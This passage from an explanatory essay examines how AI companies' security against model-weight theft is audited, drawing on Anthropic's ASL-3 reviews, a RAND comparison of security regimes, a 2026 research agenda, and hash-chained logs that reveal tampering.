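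Some of the pressure for stricter rules comes from the industry. On the day of Trump's executive order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with mandatory testing and independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such rules would also favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI.

### What Anthropic's auditors looked at

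Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard called for plans to audit both the design and the implementation of its protections. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The company did not publish the suggestions or name the auditors. A design review cannot show whether staff follow the rules.

Anthropic also listed four certifications and attestations that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2, which examines whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both also apply to ordinary software companies, and a company could pass them without anyone checking whether a 500-gigabyte copy of a model could leave its network unnoticed.

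The tests closest to that question were simulated attacks, in which outside specialists looked for weaknesses that might expose the weights. Anthropic did not report how many attacks succeeded or how far they got. It planned to bring in outside experts more often, which suggests it considered the existing reviews too infrequent. It also wanted better measures of how quickly staff closed exceptions to the controls, the sort of figure an auditor would request first.

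By May 2025, outside reviewers had examined some of Anthropic's protections, but the public had only the company's account of the results. Anthropic published more than it had to, and some secrecy about weaknesses is sensible. But its account did not show whether the second person in the two-party system had ever refused a request.

### When companies report on themselves

Other industries have longer experience of security inspections. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared US security regimes for nuclear and chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, defence contractors and payment cards. It concluded that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks.

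Advocates of independent audits draw their best evidence from health care and defence. The US government at first relied mostly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own compliance with federal rules on health records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found some without multi-factor login or adequate protection for sensitive files. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

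Inspectors can fail too. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. A 2024 review found that its audits were too narrow to judge whether electronic records were safe. In the payment-card industry, some scanning tools that check merchants' systems missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the programme expired in 2023.

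Staff numbers should be less of a problem for AI. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's security chapter assumed that its strictest rules would cover only five to 15 companies. They asked for an AI safety unit of 100 people, or more than six for each company even if there were 15. They also warned that the law's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could soon capture hundreds of models.

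Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes had improved security, because little data on security performance is public. They interviewed few current employees of AI companies. They offer strong evidence that self-reporting hides failures, but much weaker evidence on whether inspection prevents theft. Of their four options for AI, mandatory government standards, with inspections and government-run attack tests, would give the most protection and impose the heaviest burden. The lighter options are security conditions for selling to the government, an industry certificate, and voluntary cooperation.

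### Inspectors who stay

Gekker and colleagues argue for something closer to the strictest option. Their 2026 agenda says that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to verify whether AI companies follow the security standards that already exist. It proposes:

- **Government red-teaming:** officials attack a company's systems with its agreement, using what intelligence agencies know about real attackers.
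- **Continuous checks:** tests run all year, because a single visit shows only the state of the controls on that day. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends annual assessments in its *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers*.
- **Standard audit procedures:** auditors test whether controls work, instead of reading the documents that describe them.
- **Independence rules:** firms that audit a company may not also sell it advice, assessors rotate, and the government can make spot checks.

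One proposed model for continuous checks is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. If 15 AI companies each kept weights at five sites, two inspectors per site would require 150 people, 50% more than the code's drafters wanted for the entire safety unit. Inspectors might instead concentrate on the few sites that hold the strongest models.

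Irregular employs three of the agenda's authors, two of whom are co-founders with shares in the company. It declared that audit protocols were among the recommendations that could expand its market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the expert workshop. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The experts ranked audit protocols seventh in importance, but the protocols did not make the list of the ten most cost-effective projects. Specifications for top-level red-teaming came second on that list.

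The conflict of interest is a reason to give less weight to the agenda's support for audits, but the main argument doesn't depend on Irregular. Government audits of health care and defence had already shown the weakness of self-reporting. The agenda also rates government red teams above commercial ones such as Irregular.

A company could use red-teaming to estimate the share of thefts it would notice, which the earlier calculation lacked. It could place a 2-terabyte file of random numbers beside its real weights and ask the red team to steal it. Ten attempts would give only a rough estimate. If staff caught six, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But if they caught none, the company would know that its monitoring was poor.

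Mitch and colleagues found it useful that auditors in many regimes help companies understand the rules and fix gaps, which matters most to small firms. The proposed separation of auditing from advice would prevent this. But an auditor who helped design an approval system is badly placed to judge it a year later, and frontier AI companies can afford to hire separate advisers, so the stricter rule would cost them little.

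### Checklists, secrets and auditors' laptops

Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may work towards the metrics auditors check without becoming harder to steal from. The EU's registry would be easy to satisfy this way. A company could list 13 copies, never scan for a fourteenth, and pass any audit that checked only the list.

Auditors also become targets. Under the EU code, outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities may need access to its internal calculations and to a version with its safeguards removed. The code therefore requires them to have their own security procedures. A custody auditor needs less access, because digests, logs and a supervised scan are enough for the September checks, without the weights or the data key. But the finished report could still help a thief, for example by showing that one data centre's traffic meter is out by 5%. A firm that audited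 eight AI companies and kept its reports on one server would be worth attacking for those reports alone.

Companies can use the same danger as an excuse to disclose very little. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Signatories to the EU code must give the AI Office their full reports unless national security law prevents it. Those reports include outside security reviews only as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

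Gekker and colleagues suggest security-cleared assessors, strict rules for handling data, and several levels of disclosure, so that a company can't use trade secrets to block an audit. For the 2-terabyte model, the levels might be:

- **Assessors on site** see the logs, the network plans and the results of attack tests, and take no copies away.
- **The regulator** receives the findings, the deadlines for fixing them, and the number of unexplained mismatches.
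- **The public** learns who carried out the audit, what it covered, what it left out, and whether any serious finding is still open.

The public would learn much less than it does about the DNS root key, whose managers publish their ceremony scripts and audit reports. An AI company could be as open about a root-key ceremony, but not about the layout of the machines that run its models.

### Logs that reveal changes

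Assessors who can't take copies away need to know that the log they read in October is the one the machines wrote in September. The company can chain the entries together, a simpler relative of the public certificate logs:

- digest 1 = Hash(entry 1)
- digest 2 = Hash(entry 2 ‖ digest 1)
- digest 3 = Hash(entry 3 ‖ digest 2)

Suppose the company sends the latest digest to the regulator every hour. A month of 32-byte digests takes up about 23 kilobytes and reveals nothing useful about the entries. If an insider deletes an entry from 3 September, every later digest changes and no longer matches the regulator's list. The insider could still rewrite entries added since the last report, but more frequent reports would shorten that period.

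The chain protects entries once they are written, but it cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or a session that nobody logged. A company can partly address unlogged sessions by making the log a condition of access. The security module would not unwrap the data key until the log had returned a signed receipt for the request, much as Chrome rejects certificates that lack proof of logging. The log would then record every key that left the module and the server that received it. It would not show whether someone later copied the weights out of that server's memory.
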